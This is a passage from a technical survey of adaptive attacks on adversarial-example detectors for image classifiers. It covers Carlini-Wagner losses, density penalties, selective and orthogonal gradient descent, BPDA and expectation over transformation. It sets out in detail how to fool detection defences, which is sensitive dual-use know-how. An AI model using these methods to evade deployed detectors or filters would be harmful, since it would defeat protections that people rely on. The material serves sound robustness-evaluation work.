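Carlini and Wagner built G from logits so that it would be mostly linear, which lets a single constant c work throughout the search. Their original loss uses logits for the same reason. A detector's probability would be much less suitable because, at a detector logit of 10, the probability is 99.995% and its slope is about 5,500 times smaller than at the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, failed for a similar reason.

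For detectors that output only a probability, *MetaAdvDet* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) sets the extra logit to twice the probability times the largest class logit. If the largest class logit is 5, a probability of 0.7 gives 7, which is above it, and a probability of 0.35 gives 3.5, which is below it, as a threshold of 0.5 requires. But once the detector is nearly certain, the extra logit stays close to twice the largest class logit and gives the search little guidance. The detector's own logit is a better choice if it is available inside the network.

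Their test also differs from Carlini and Wagner's in that the detector learns from a few of the white-box examples before they measure its performance on others. The result therefore describes how quickly the detector adapts to an attack, and the attacker cannot respond to the updated detector.

An attacker facing several detectors can add one extra class for each. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) does this for four detectors, any one of which can then make the combined function reject the image. The authors left out a fifth because they could not differentiate it as the attack required. Since the attack does not optimise images against this fifth detector, an alarm from it is weak evidence of robustness.

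### Results against separate detector networks

Using G, Carlini and Wagner evaded Gong and colleagues' detector on every MNIST image they tried. The detector had caught 98% of the examples from an attack that ignored it, so almost all of the new attack's success came from adding the detector to the objective. The attack worked the same way on CIFAR-10.

They used the same function to completely defeat the detector of Metzen and colleagues, which reads the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. The method needed no change, because the inner layers are themselves functions of the pixels and the gradient passes through them.

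Metzen and colleagues had already tried a joint attack, whose objective was a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's loss. With 30% or 40% of the weight on the detector, its accuracy on a balanced mix of ordinary and adversarial images fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. They then retrained the detector on attacks that adapted to it during training, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every weighting. Carlini and Wagner trained the detector they attacked without this adaptive step, so their result does not show how well the retrained detector would do against G.

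An attack on G can also have a low success rate because the attack itself is weak. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), fewer than 7% of the images from a Carlini-Wagner attack on G fooled both the defended classifier and its detector. But the same attack did worse against the undefended classifier than an attack that ignored the detector, and the paper suggests that the joint model gave a weaker gradient signal. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore have come from the weaker attack.

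### The detector's score as a penalty

Other detectors compute a density or a distance, which does not convert naturally into a class logit. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that an adversarial image labelled "dog" may still look unlike real dogs inside the network. They compared the image's activations in the last hidden layer, φ(x), with those of training images from the predicted class t. Their kernel density estimate, averaged over those images, is

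KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²), summed over the training images s in Xₜ

Xₜ is the set of training images in class t, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. The detector rejects images whose density is too low. Carlini and Wagner's paper omits the minus sign in this formula's exponent, which Feinman and colleagues' definition includes. Without it, the density would rise as the image moved away from the training data.

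Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to the usual objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), where ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − b, 0)

The paper writes the constant b as ε, but it is a density level, not a distortion limit. Carlini and Wagner set it to the median of −log KDE over the training set, so the penalty reaches zero once the image has a higher density than half of the training images. Any usable threshold should accept such an image, because a threshold that rejected it would reject about half of ordinary images. The attacker therefore does not need to know the exact threshold.

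The logarithm keeps the penalty on a manageable scale. Suppose an image lies at squared distances of 1 and 4 from two training images, in units of σ². The density is 0.19, and its negative logarithm is 1.6. For a second image, at squared distances of 9 and 16, the density is about 3,000 times smaller, but the negative logarithm rises only to 9.7. If b is 2, the penalty is zero for the first image and 7.7 for the second.

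The attacker searches in two phases. The first runs the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, which finds an image with the target label that the detector usually rejects. The second starts from this image and minimises the full objective, including the penalty. Splitting the search lets the attacker use a different constant c in each phase. It also determines which training images to compare with, because the starting image already has the target label.

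Comparing each candidate with the whole training set at every step would be slow, so Carlini and Wagner used a random sample of 100 training images, less than 5% of the total. The attack still evaded the detector on MNIST, which suggested that an attacker would not need the defender's data. To test this, they gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%, and the attack still worked.

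On CIFAR-10, even when the attack ignored the density detector, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. A threshold that rejected the adversarial images would have rejected most of the originals first.

Feinman and colleagues also proposed combining the density with a dropout-based uncertainty score, and the combination reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner attacked the two scores as separate detectors. An attack on the combined detector would need both scores in its objective, since evading each one alone does not guarantee evading them together.

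### Signs, floors and later penalty attacks

The penalty form is simple to adapt, but attackers can easily give the detector's term the wrong sign. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, detect attacks with a network that outputs the probability that an image is real and the probability that it belongs to the predicted class. The detector rejects images with low values, so the attacker wants high ones. The printed objective adds both probabilities to a loss that the attack minimises, which would make detection more likely. They presumably subtracted them in practice, because all 1,000 of their CIFAR-10 test images could reach a target class undetected when the size of the change was not limited. They tried a range of weights for the detector's term and chose 5, which fooled both the classifier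 and the detector most often.

*USAD* (2026) uses a penalty attack with no adjustable weight. The attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, within an L-infinity limit. The detector computes this statistic by comparing a set of altered images with a set of ordinary ones, so all the altered images share one detection term and the attacker has to optimise them together.

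Neither of these objectives puts a floor under the detector's term, as the density attack does. In that attack, the penalty stops at zero once the image looks ordinary enough, and the search then works only on the label and the distance. Without a floor, the search keeps making the image look more ordinary than necessary. A sum without floors can also hide a failure. If the classifier's term is −2 and the detector's term is 1, the total is −1, which would suggest success even though the detector still rejects the image.

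Vashagh and Razavi-Far recently attacked four detectors with fixed scoring rules, including each detector's own score in the attack objective and using an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Two of the rules used the classifier's outputs and two used its internal activations. Across three datasets, between 97% and 100% of the successful adversarial images passed the detector. On CIFAR-10, the AUC of all four detectors fell to about 3% or less, meaning that adversarial images almost always scored as more ordinary than real ones.

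Their own detector did better because they had trained it on attacks against itself. It is a second classifier that rejects an image when it gives low probability to the label the first classifier chose. Under the same kind of attack, between 51% and 57% of adversarial images passed. Without the adaptive training, 99.8% passed on CIFAR-10. Training against one joint objective gave real protection, but on CIFAR-10 little of it carried over to the L2 attack mentioned earlier, a type of attack not used in the training. Under that attack, 95.6% still passed.

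### A filter as another layer

Some defences alter the image before classifying it. Xin Li and Fuxin Li (2016) proposed replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it, hoping the blur would erase the attacker's changes. It does erase many changes when the attacker hasn't accounted for the blur. In Carlini and Wagner's test, 80% of adversarial images that only just crossed the decision boundary were classified correctly after blurring.

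Averaging over a 3 × 3 square is the same operation as a convolutional layer whose nine weights are all 1/9. The attacker can therefore put the blur at the front of the network and attack the result:

F′(x) = F(blur(x))

The gradient now accounts for the blur, so an attack on F′ favours smooth changes, unlike an attack on F alone. A checkerboard of changes that alternate between +0.09 and −0.09 mostly cancels out, because each square contains five changes of one sign and four of the other, leaving ±0.01. A uniform change of +0.09 passes through intact. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack on F′ needed no larger changes than an attack on the unprotected network.

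The same approach works for any filter with a usable gradient, and an attacker can combine it with the other constructions. For instance, if a system rejected images whose label changed after blurring, the attacker could add the losses for F and F′ so that both the image and its blurred version received the target label.

### Leaving the detector's features unchanged

An attacker who knows which features a detector measures can sometimes avoid changing them. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a combination of patterns called components, ordered from those that vary most across the training images to those that hardly vary. Adversarial examples seemed to rely unusually heavily on the later components.

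Carlini and Wagner reproduced this finding on MNIST and traced it to the pixels near the border, which are almost always exactly zero because the digits sit in the middle of the image. The last 74 of the 784 components mostly describe these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. An ordinary attack makes some border pixels slightly positive, which stands out against the zeros. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the images have no such border. The detector had relied on a peculiarity of MNIST rather than a general property of adversarial examples.

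Even on MNIST, the attacker can evade it by changing only the first k components:

x′ = x + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

The vectors v₁ to vₖ are the first k patterns, and the attack searches over the weights u₁ to uₖ. This leaves the later components of x′ identical to those of the original image, so a detector that looks only at these components must classify both images the same way. The objective therefore needs no penalty term for the detector, and no weight for such a term. The attacker has to keep pixel values within their limits during the search, because clipping them afterwards could alter the later components.

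The restriction would fail if the first k components left too little room for an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence that trained classifiers on only the first few components, so that changes to the others had no effect. Carlini and Wagner attacked 26 such classifiers, which kept between 9 and 784 components, and found that even the most resistant was easier to attack than almost any standard, unprotected convolutional network. The first components therefore leave enough room for an attack, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed that images made under this restriction evade Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

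### What weaker tests had missed

Several of these detectors had looked strong because their developers tested them against weak attacks. For example, the detection rate of Metzen and colleagues' detector fell from 99% to 81%, with 28% false positives, under a Carlini-Wagner attack that was not designed to evade it. At those rates, if 10 images in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would catch about 8 of them and raise about 277 false alarms. Carlini and Wagner found the detector hard to train, even after trying many settings, so a better-trained version might do somewhat better.

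On MNIST, the detectors of Grosse and Gong caught nearly all images from two older attacks. On CIFAR-10, for which their developers had made no claims, the detectors had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of Carlini-Wagner images.

Li and Li also proposed a detector that applies PCA to the network's inner layers and rejects an image if it fails any of a series of tests. The first test caught 80% of the images from an older attack on ImageNet without rejecting any ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner measured a 62% detection rate against their own attack on MNIST, with 37% false positives. False positives accumulate across the tests, and the full series rejected 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An adaptive attack would have added little to these results.

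Tests that leave the detector out of the objective are still common. *VoteAlign* (2026) optimises its attacks for misclassification alone, then runs the images through each detector. Its detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who ignores the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026), by contrast, attacks the classifier and detector together in its final evaluation.

### Choosing a construction

The best loss to try first usually depends on the form of the detector. If the network already has a "reject" class, the attacker can attack the network directly. If the detector is a separate neural network with a logit, G is a good first attempt as long as the largest class logit stays positive, and m + Z_D works without that condition. A density, distance or other statistic fits more easily into a penalty. The attacker should put the statistic on a scale that changes gradually, set a floor at a value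 well within the normal range, and start from an image that already fools the classifier. Whichever loss the attacker uses, the attacked network should include any filter that the defence applies to the image.

Holding the detector's features constant works best when the detector depends on a few known features and the classifier responds to many others. If this restricted attack fails, the attacker should let those features change and penalise the detector's score instead, because the detector's threshold allows some variation that the restricted attack cannot use.

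Trying more than one loss is worthwhile, even when the first choice seems natural. When Yin and colleagues attacked their detectors alone, raising the largest wrong-class detector logit worked much better than using the same logits in a standard Carlini-Wagner or cross-entropy loss. Testers can start from Carlini and Wagner's working code for the 2017 attacks, which is available on the page *Breaking Neural Network Detection Schemes*. Whatever the loss, the tester should run every final image through the original classifier and detector at the deployed threshold, and count only images that are both misclassified by the classifier and accepted by the detector.

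## Balancing the two goals during the search

An attacker who adds the detector's score to the objective as a penalty has to decide how much the penalty should count. Within a fixed distortion limit, the usual choice is a weighted sum:

minimise L(x′) + λ · g(x′), with x′ within ε of x

L is the classifier's loss for the target label t. The term g(x′) = s(x′) − τ is the detector's score minus its threshold, so the detector rejects x′ when g is positive. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much evading the detector matters relative to fooling the classifier. This kind of search often fails even though some image within the limit would fool both.

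### Why one weight may not be enough

The search must meet two difficult conditions, one on the classifier's label and one on the detector's verdict, whereas PGD against a classifier alone has only the first. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that minimising a weighted sum of the two losses is only guaranteed to work for convex functions, which have no worse local minima for a search to get stuck in, and neural networks are not convex.

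A hypothetical search can reach three images. The classifier's loss is the logit gap, which is negative once the target label has the highest logit.

| Image | Logit gap | Detector score minus threshold | Sum if λ = 1 | Sum if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| C | 1 | −3 | −2 | −5 |

Only B fools both the classifier and the detector, but no value of λ gives B the lowest sum. A has the lowest sum when λ is below 1.5, and C has the lowest when λ is above 1.5.

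Images A and C are examples of what Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste, where the attack satisfies one condition by much more than necessary while the other still fails. In A, the target's logit leads by 5, though any lead would be enough. The attacker could have used some of the distortion that produced this lead to lower the detector's score.

Setting a minimum of zero for each term solves the problem in this example. The sums become λ for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so B has the lowest sum for any positive λ. But the minimum has no effect while both conditions fail, and λ then determines the direction of the search.

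The right weight λ can also change during the search. Suppose a small step towards the target class, taken near the clean image, lowers the classifier's loss by 1 and raises the detector's score by 0.5. The search takes this step only if λ is below 2. Later, the image has the target label but the detector rejects it, and a step that lowers the detector's score by 1 raises the classifier's loss by 5. The search takes that step only if λ is above 5. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem in their density attack by leaving the detector out of the first phase.

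Even at a single point, the range of workable weights can be narrow. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of the detector's score is (−0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, but they point in largely opposite directions, so a step that lowers the loss tends to raise the score. A step on the weighted sum lowers both only if the detector's weight, λ, is between 0.8 and 1.25. If the detector's gradient were ten times smaller, λ would have to be between 8 and 12.5. The strength of the unweighted attack on *USAD* therefore depends on whether its two terms happen to have similar scales.

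Conflicts this strong occur in practice. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector that checks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers. For 1,000 images that already fooled the classifier, they compared the direction that favours misclassification with the direction that lowers one of the detector's two component scores. The median cosine between the two directions was −0.762, where −1 means exactly opposite, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images.

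### The honeypot detector

Carlini developed an alternative to the weighted sum while attacking a defence from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), which deliberately adds a weakness to the classifier. The defence puts a faint pattern, such as a few small squares of random noise, on some training images and trains the network to give all of these images a chosen label. This pattern, which the paper calls a trapdoor or honeypot, creates an easy route to that label. Gradient attacks tend to follow it and produce images whose activations inside the network resemble those of the trapdoor, even if the images look nothing like it.

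The defender records a signature, the average activation pattern just before the softmax for images that contain the trapdoor. The detector rejects an image if the cosine similarity between the image's activations and the signature is above a threshold. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from six attacks not designed to evade it, at a 5% false positive rate.

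In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) first tried a weighted sum of the two goals, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on the perturbation. A weight λ of 5 was too small and 10 was too large, but 8 reduced the detector's AUC to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same kind of objective without success, and Carlini could not explain why his attempt worked.

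He then dropped the weight and alternated between the two goals. Whenever the classifier mislabelled the image, the attack took a step to lower the detector's score. Otherwise, it took a step to raise the classifier's loss, after removing the part that would also affect the detector. This reduced the AUC to 0.02, and at a 10% false positive rate the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

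Keeping the signature secret did not protect the defence. Ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, so Carlini could estimate the signature by running such an attack on many images and averaging their activations.

In the final version of their paper, Shan and colleagues test two attacks developed with Carlini. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time. When the detector compared only a random 5% of the activations, the success rate fell to about 40%. They call these results preliminary and say that stronger attacks need study.

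### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues, a group that includes Carlini, developed this approach into two general attacks. Selective gradient descent follows one gradient at a time:

if C(x′) ≠ t: x′ ← Π(x′ − α · ∇L(x′))

if C(x′) = t: x′ ← Π(x′ − α · ∇g(x′))

The step size α and the projection Π are the same as in PGD. The attack works on the label until the classifier outputs t, then on the detector's score, and returns to the label if the output changes from t. It never adds the two gradients, so there is no λ to tune. However, it keeps lowering the detector's score even after the detector accepts the image, which can change the label from t. The attacker should therefore save any image that the classifier labels t and the detector accepts as soon as it appears.

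When the gradients conflict, each step undoes part of the previous one. In the two-pixel example, a step that lowers the classifier's loss by α raises the detector's score by 0.8α. The next step lowers the detector's score by α but raises the loss by 0.8α. After both steps, the loss and the score have each fallen by only 0.2α.

Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. The update is x′ ← Π(x′ − α · v), where

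if C(x′) ≠ t: v = ∇L − (∇L · ∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

if C(x′) = t: v = ∇g − (∇g · ∇L / ‖∇L‖²) ∇L

In the example, the dot product of the two gradients is −0.8, so while the label is still wrong

v = (1, 0) − (−0.8) · (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)

The dot product of v with the detector's gradient is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0, so the step leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order. Any change comes from the curvature of the score and becomes negligible for small steps. The classifier's loss still falls by 0.36α. Once the image has the target label, the rule gives v = (0, 0.6), which lowers the detector's score by 0.36α and leaves the loss unchanged.

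The table compares the effect of two steps under each rule, treating the gradients as constant.

| Rule | Change in classifier's loss | Change in detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selective, one step for each goal | −0.2α | −0.2α |
| Orthogonal, one step for each goal | −0.36α | −0.36α |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | −1.2α | +0.6α |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | −0.4α | −0.4α |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | +1.2α | −2.4α |

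A weighted sum with the right λ does slightly better here than the orthogonal rule, but the orthogonal rule makes progress on both goals without the attacker having to find that λ.

### Getting the projection right

The formulas above differ from those in the original paper. Bryniarski and colleagues state that each step should be orthogonal to the gradient of the other goal, but their printed formula, read in standard notation, subtracts the projection of the detector's gradient onto the classifier's. In the example, this gives (1, 0) − (−0.8, 0) = (1.8, 0), a longer step along the classifier's gradient that raises the detector's score by 1.44α. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) repeats this notation.

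Carlini's earlier formula is wrong in a different way, because it divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths instead of the squared length of the detector's gradient. This makes no difference when both have length 1, but if the classifier's gradient is (10, 0), the formula gives (9.36, 0.48) instead of (3.6, 4.8), and the step is no longer orthogonal to the detector's gradient. Anyone implementing the attack can check for this error by computing the dot product of the two, which should be close to zero.

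Later operations can also make the step no longer orthogonal. Under an L-infinity limit, attackers often keep only the sign of each component, which turns (0.36, 0.48) into (1, 1). That step raises the detector's score by 0.2α, compared with 0.8α from following the classifier's gradient. Clipping pixels to the distortion limit can have a similar effect.

### Results against four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken, at least in the versions they attacked. Besides the honeypot defence, they chose three others:

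- Dense-layer analysis, by Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, trains a second network to recognise attacks from the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector, by Tian and colleagues (2021), compares the classifier's outputs with those of a second classifier that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. It relies on the idea that adversarial images lie near sharply curved decision boundaries, where the two are more likely to disagree.
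- The steganalysis detector, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, borrows methods for finding messages hidden in images and looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

Every attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label and counted as a success only if the classifier output that label and the detector accepted the image. The table gives success rates at an L-infinity limit of 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate, next to the defenders' figures as Bryniarski and colleagues report them.

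| Detector | Defenders' figure | Orthogonal | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | not tested |

With perturbations limited to 8/255, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The developers of the honeypot and dense-layer detectors confirmed that the adversarial images worked.

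The defenders' figures are less certain than the attack results. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain how they got the two "at most" figures. Sperl and colleagues had themselves reported an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack that succeeded on 84.1% of CIFAR-10 images, but with a mean L2 distortion of 5.06. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.01 allows an L2 distortion of at most 0.55 on such an image. On that scale, the selective attack achieved about the same success rate with less than an eighth of the distortion.

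The honeypot result also needs qualifying, because Bryniarski and colleagues do not report a test in which the defender keeps changing which activations are ignored, as Shan and colleagues had suggested doing. They describe the version they attacked as leaving the same random sample of activations out of both the signature and the comparison.

Neither rule was consistently better. Selective descent did much better against dense-layer analysis, while orthogonal descent had a small lead on two other detectors. That lead grew at a 50% false positive rate, where the orthogonal attack succeeded on 93% of honeypot images and the selective attack on 50.5%. Bryniarski and colleagues do not explain why the result reversed on dense-layer analysis. Strongly opposed gradients may leave the orthogonal attack with very small steps. At a cosine of −0.8 between the gradients, it keeps 36% of the original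 progress on the current goal, at −0.95 it keeps about 10%, and at −1 it cannot move.

### When part of the detector has no usable gradient

All of these rules need a gradient from the detector. Liu and colleagues argued that attackers could not directly apply such methods to their detector because it was not a neural network. The detector subtracts neighbouring pixels, rounds the differences to whole numbers and counts how often one difference follows another. An ensemble of simple linear classifiers then uses these counts to classify the image as normal or adversarial. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves every rounded difference the same, so the counts do not change and their gradient is zero.

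An attacker can get around this with a differentiable stand-in, a smooth function that behaves roughly like the original step. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count with the sum of the differences in a bin divided by the bin's value. Suppose the bin for 2 holds every difference from 2 up to 3, and contains 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9. The true count is 3, but the stand-in gives 7.3 / 2 = 3.65. The value is a little off, but raising any of the differences by 0.1 now raises the result by 0.05, which gives the search a direction.

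As printed, this formula divides by zero for the bin at 0, so an implementation needs a different rule for that bin. One option is to split each difference between the bins for the two nearest whole numbers, which gives every bin a usable slope. A difference of 2.4 then adds 0.6 to the count for 2 and 0.4 to the count for 3.

The ensemble of linear classifiers was also hard to differentiate, so Bryniarski and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network on the same kind of counts. They describe this network in one place as the detector under attack, and in another as a source of gradients for attacking the original. The 98.8% success rate is therefore good evidence that an attacker can manipulate the counts, but weaker evidence about Liu and colleagues' complete system. The test also did not cover the richer set of features that Liu and colleagues proposed.

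An attacker can often keep the original component and use the stand-in only to compute gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a rounding step, the attack rounds 2.4 to 2, as the real detector would, but treats the slope as 1 when computing the gradient. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives JPEG compression as another component that needs this treatment. Yun and colleagues used BPDA for the part of their detector that converts a score into its rank among the scores of ordinary images, a rank that stays constant between one ordinary score and the next.

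### Choosing a rule for a new detector

Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly, because it is only one way to avoid perturbation waste and may be the wrong one for a future defence.

The results of Yun and colleagues support this warning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a 5% false positive rate, orthogonal descent left their system with 33.7% robust accuracy. A weighted sum with BPDA reduced this to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on λ. Part of the difference may come from the weighted attack targeting the detector's complete combined score, rather than from how it balanced the goals. Either way, a tester who ran only the orthogonal attack would have overestimated the system's robustness by at least 10 percentage points.

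The same paper shows how a weaker attack's result can become a benchmark. Its comparison of defences under the orthogonal attack gives dense-layer analysis 62.6% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.01, which matches the attack's 37.4% success rate. The selective attack succeeded 83% of the time under the same conditions, so robust accuracy is at most 17%.

Recent evaluations still use selective gradient descent. *GeoDetect* (2026), for example, proposes a detector for models that combine images and text, and tests it against both this method and a weighted objective.

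Defenders have also started training detectors against these attacks. Lapid and colleagues trained theirs on images made with orthogonal descent, with perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 16/255. Before this training, most detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD and close to 0 against selective and orthogonal descent. Afterwards, the latter two attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time at a 5% false positive rate.

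These figures probably overstate the improvement. The final tests used the same family of attacks as the training, and the attacks tended to succeed more often at smaller distortion limits, with success rates reaching 17% in some cases. A larger limit cannot make the attacker's task harder, so a success rate that falls as the limit grows means the search fails to find adversarial images that exist.

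## Attacking a detector that uses randomness

An attacker with a copy of a fixed detector can find out how the real one will respond to any image. A randomised detector draws new random values each time it checks an image, so it may accept an image once and reject it the next time. If it accepts an altered image in 30% of draws, the image may pass on the attacker's copy, but the real detector will reject it 70% of the time.

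An attacker who computes a gradient with one set of random values learns how to evade the detector with those values, but the real system will draw others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that a white-box attacker knows everything about a randomised defence, including the distribution of its random values, but not the values it will draw. The attacker therefore needs an image that evades the detector for most draws.

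### The dropout detector

Dropout normally switches off random units of a network only during training, but Feinman and colleagues left it on afterwards, at a rate of 0.5, and passed each image through the network many times. They expected the predictions to stay nearly the same for an ordinary image and to vary for an adversarial one. They relied on a 2015 result by Gal and Ghahramani, who treated this variation as an estimate of the network's uncertainty.

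The detector's score is

U(x) = (1/L) · Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) · Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

Here L is the number of passes and Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from pass r. U is the sum of the variances of these probabilities across passes, so it is zero if every pass gives the same probabilities. The detector rejects an image when U exceeds a threshold τ. Feinman and colleagues used 50 passes. Carlini and Wagner used 30 and found that using more than 20 made little difference.

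This invented example has two classes, cat and dog, and four passes.

| Image | Probability of dog in each pass | U | Verdict if τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.0025 | Accept |
| Altered cat | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.24 | Reject |

Carlini and Wagner found that, with τ = 0.02, the detector caught 96% of images from two older attacks on MNIST, with a false positive rate below 1%. It also did well against the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, catching 75% of the images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

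Feinman and colleagues' own measurements on CIFAR-10 showed a weakness in the uncertainty score U. An attack that stopped as soon as the label changed raised U for 83.4% of images, but when the same attack continued well past the decision boundary, it raised U for only 4.0%. These strongly misclassified images usually had lower uncertainty than the originals, though the density score still exposed most of them.

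### Why the first joint attack failed

Carlini and Wagner first reused the function G that had worked against separate detector networks, with U(x) − τ in place of the detector's logit. The extra class then has the logit

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (1 + U(x) − τ) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ, where n is the number of ordinary classes

The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to its loss rather than to the detector's randomness. U depends on probabilities instead of logits, so its slope varies too much for any single constant c to balance it against the distance.

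Suppose dog leads by 10 logits in half of the passes and cat leads by 10 in the other half. U is then about 0.5, which is 25 times the threshold. But every probability is very close to 0 or 1, where its curve is almost flat, so the search gets almost no guidance from U about how to lower it.

The formula also keeps any safety margin small. U cannot be negative, so with τ = 0.02 the extra logit is at least 98% of the largest class logit. If the target's logit is 10, it can exceed the extra logit by at most 0.2, however certain the network is.

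### Making the sampled networks agree

In their second attack, Carlini and Wagner left U out of the objective. They sampled K versions of the network, each with a different set of units switched off, and added up the usual logit losses:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

Each ℓⱼ is the Carlini-Wagner loss for sampled network j. In the example above, every network that still classifies the image as "cat" now contributes a loss of 10 with a usable slope. Networks in which dog leads by κ contribute nothing, so the search concentrates on the others. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, although it needed larger changes to the image.

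U falls because the networks all give the same answer a high probability. Agreement on the label alone would not make U low enough to evade the detector. If half the passes give dog a probability of 0.55 and half give it 0.95, every pass labels the image "dog", but U is 0.08 and the detector rejects the image. If dog leads by at least 5 logits in every pass, its probability is always above 99.3%, and U cannot exceed 0.00003. The margin κ therefore accounts for much of the attack's success in evading the detector.

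The attacker never sees the networks that the defender will sample, but an image that fools enough networks sampled by the attacker will probably fool new ones too. On MNIST, 90% of these images even fooled a second copy of the system, which Carlini and Wagner had trained on different data.

### Expectation over transformation

The dropout attack is one case of a general method called expectation over transformation, or EOT. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The search optimises a single object over a whole distribution of viewpoints. Against a randomised detector, the detector's random values take the place of the viewpoints:

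minimise E[J(x′, r)] ≈ (1/K) · (J(x′, r₁) + … + J(x′, r_K))

J is the joint objective, and r is one draw of all the random values in the classifier and detector. The gradient of J averaged over r is the average of the gradients of J, so at each step the attacker draws K new samples of r, computes the gradient for each, and follows their average.

The error in the averaged gradient falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages 0.2 over all possible draws but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. PGD under an L-infinity limit uses only the gradient's sign. If the variation is normal, the chance that the averaged gradient has the correct sign is as follows.

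| Draws per step | Typical error | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 98% |

Errors at different steps also partly cancel, so an attack can succeed with few draws per step. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten draws per step to attack stochastic activation pruning, a classifier defence that resembles dropout but drops some units more often than others. Its developers had tested it only with a single-step gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues also fixed a numerical problem in the gradients, and their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

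An attack on a randomised defence succeeds with some probability, so the tester has to decide what counts as success. Athalye and colleagues also reported a strict measure, in which an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the image in all ten of ten trials. An image that fools the classifier 90% of the time passes this test only 35% of the time, and one that fools it 99% of the time passes 90% of the time. The trials should use new random values, since the attacker's search may have fitted the image to the values used during the search.

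### Random resizing and random outputs

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed a classifier defence that resizes and pads each image at random. For a classifier that takes images 299 pixels square, the defence resizes the image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black square 331 pixels wide. There are 4 possible positions for an image 330 pixels wide and 1,089 for one 299 pixels wide. In total, there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

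The defence looked strong because images made by iterative attacks often stopped working when the pattern changed, even in a test with only four padding positions. The developers' strongest attack optimised each image over a small, fixed set of patterns and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 32.8%. According to Athalye and colleagues, the developers dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible" and said that it might not converge.

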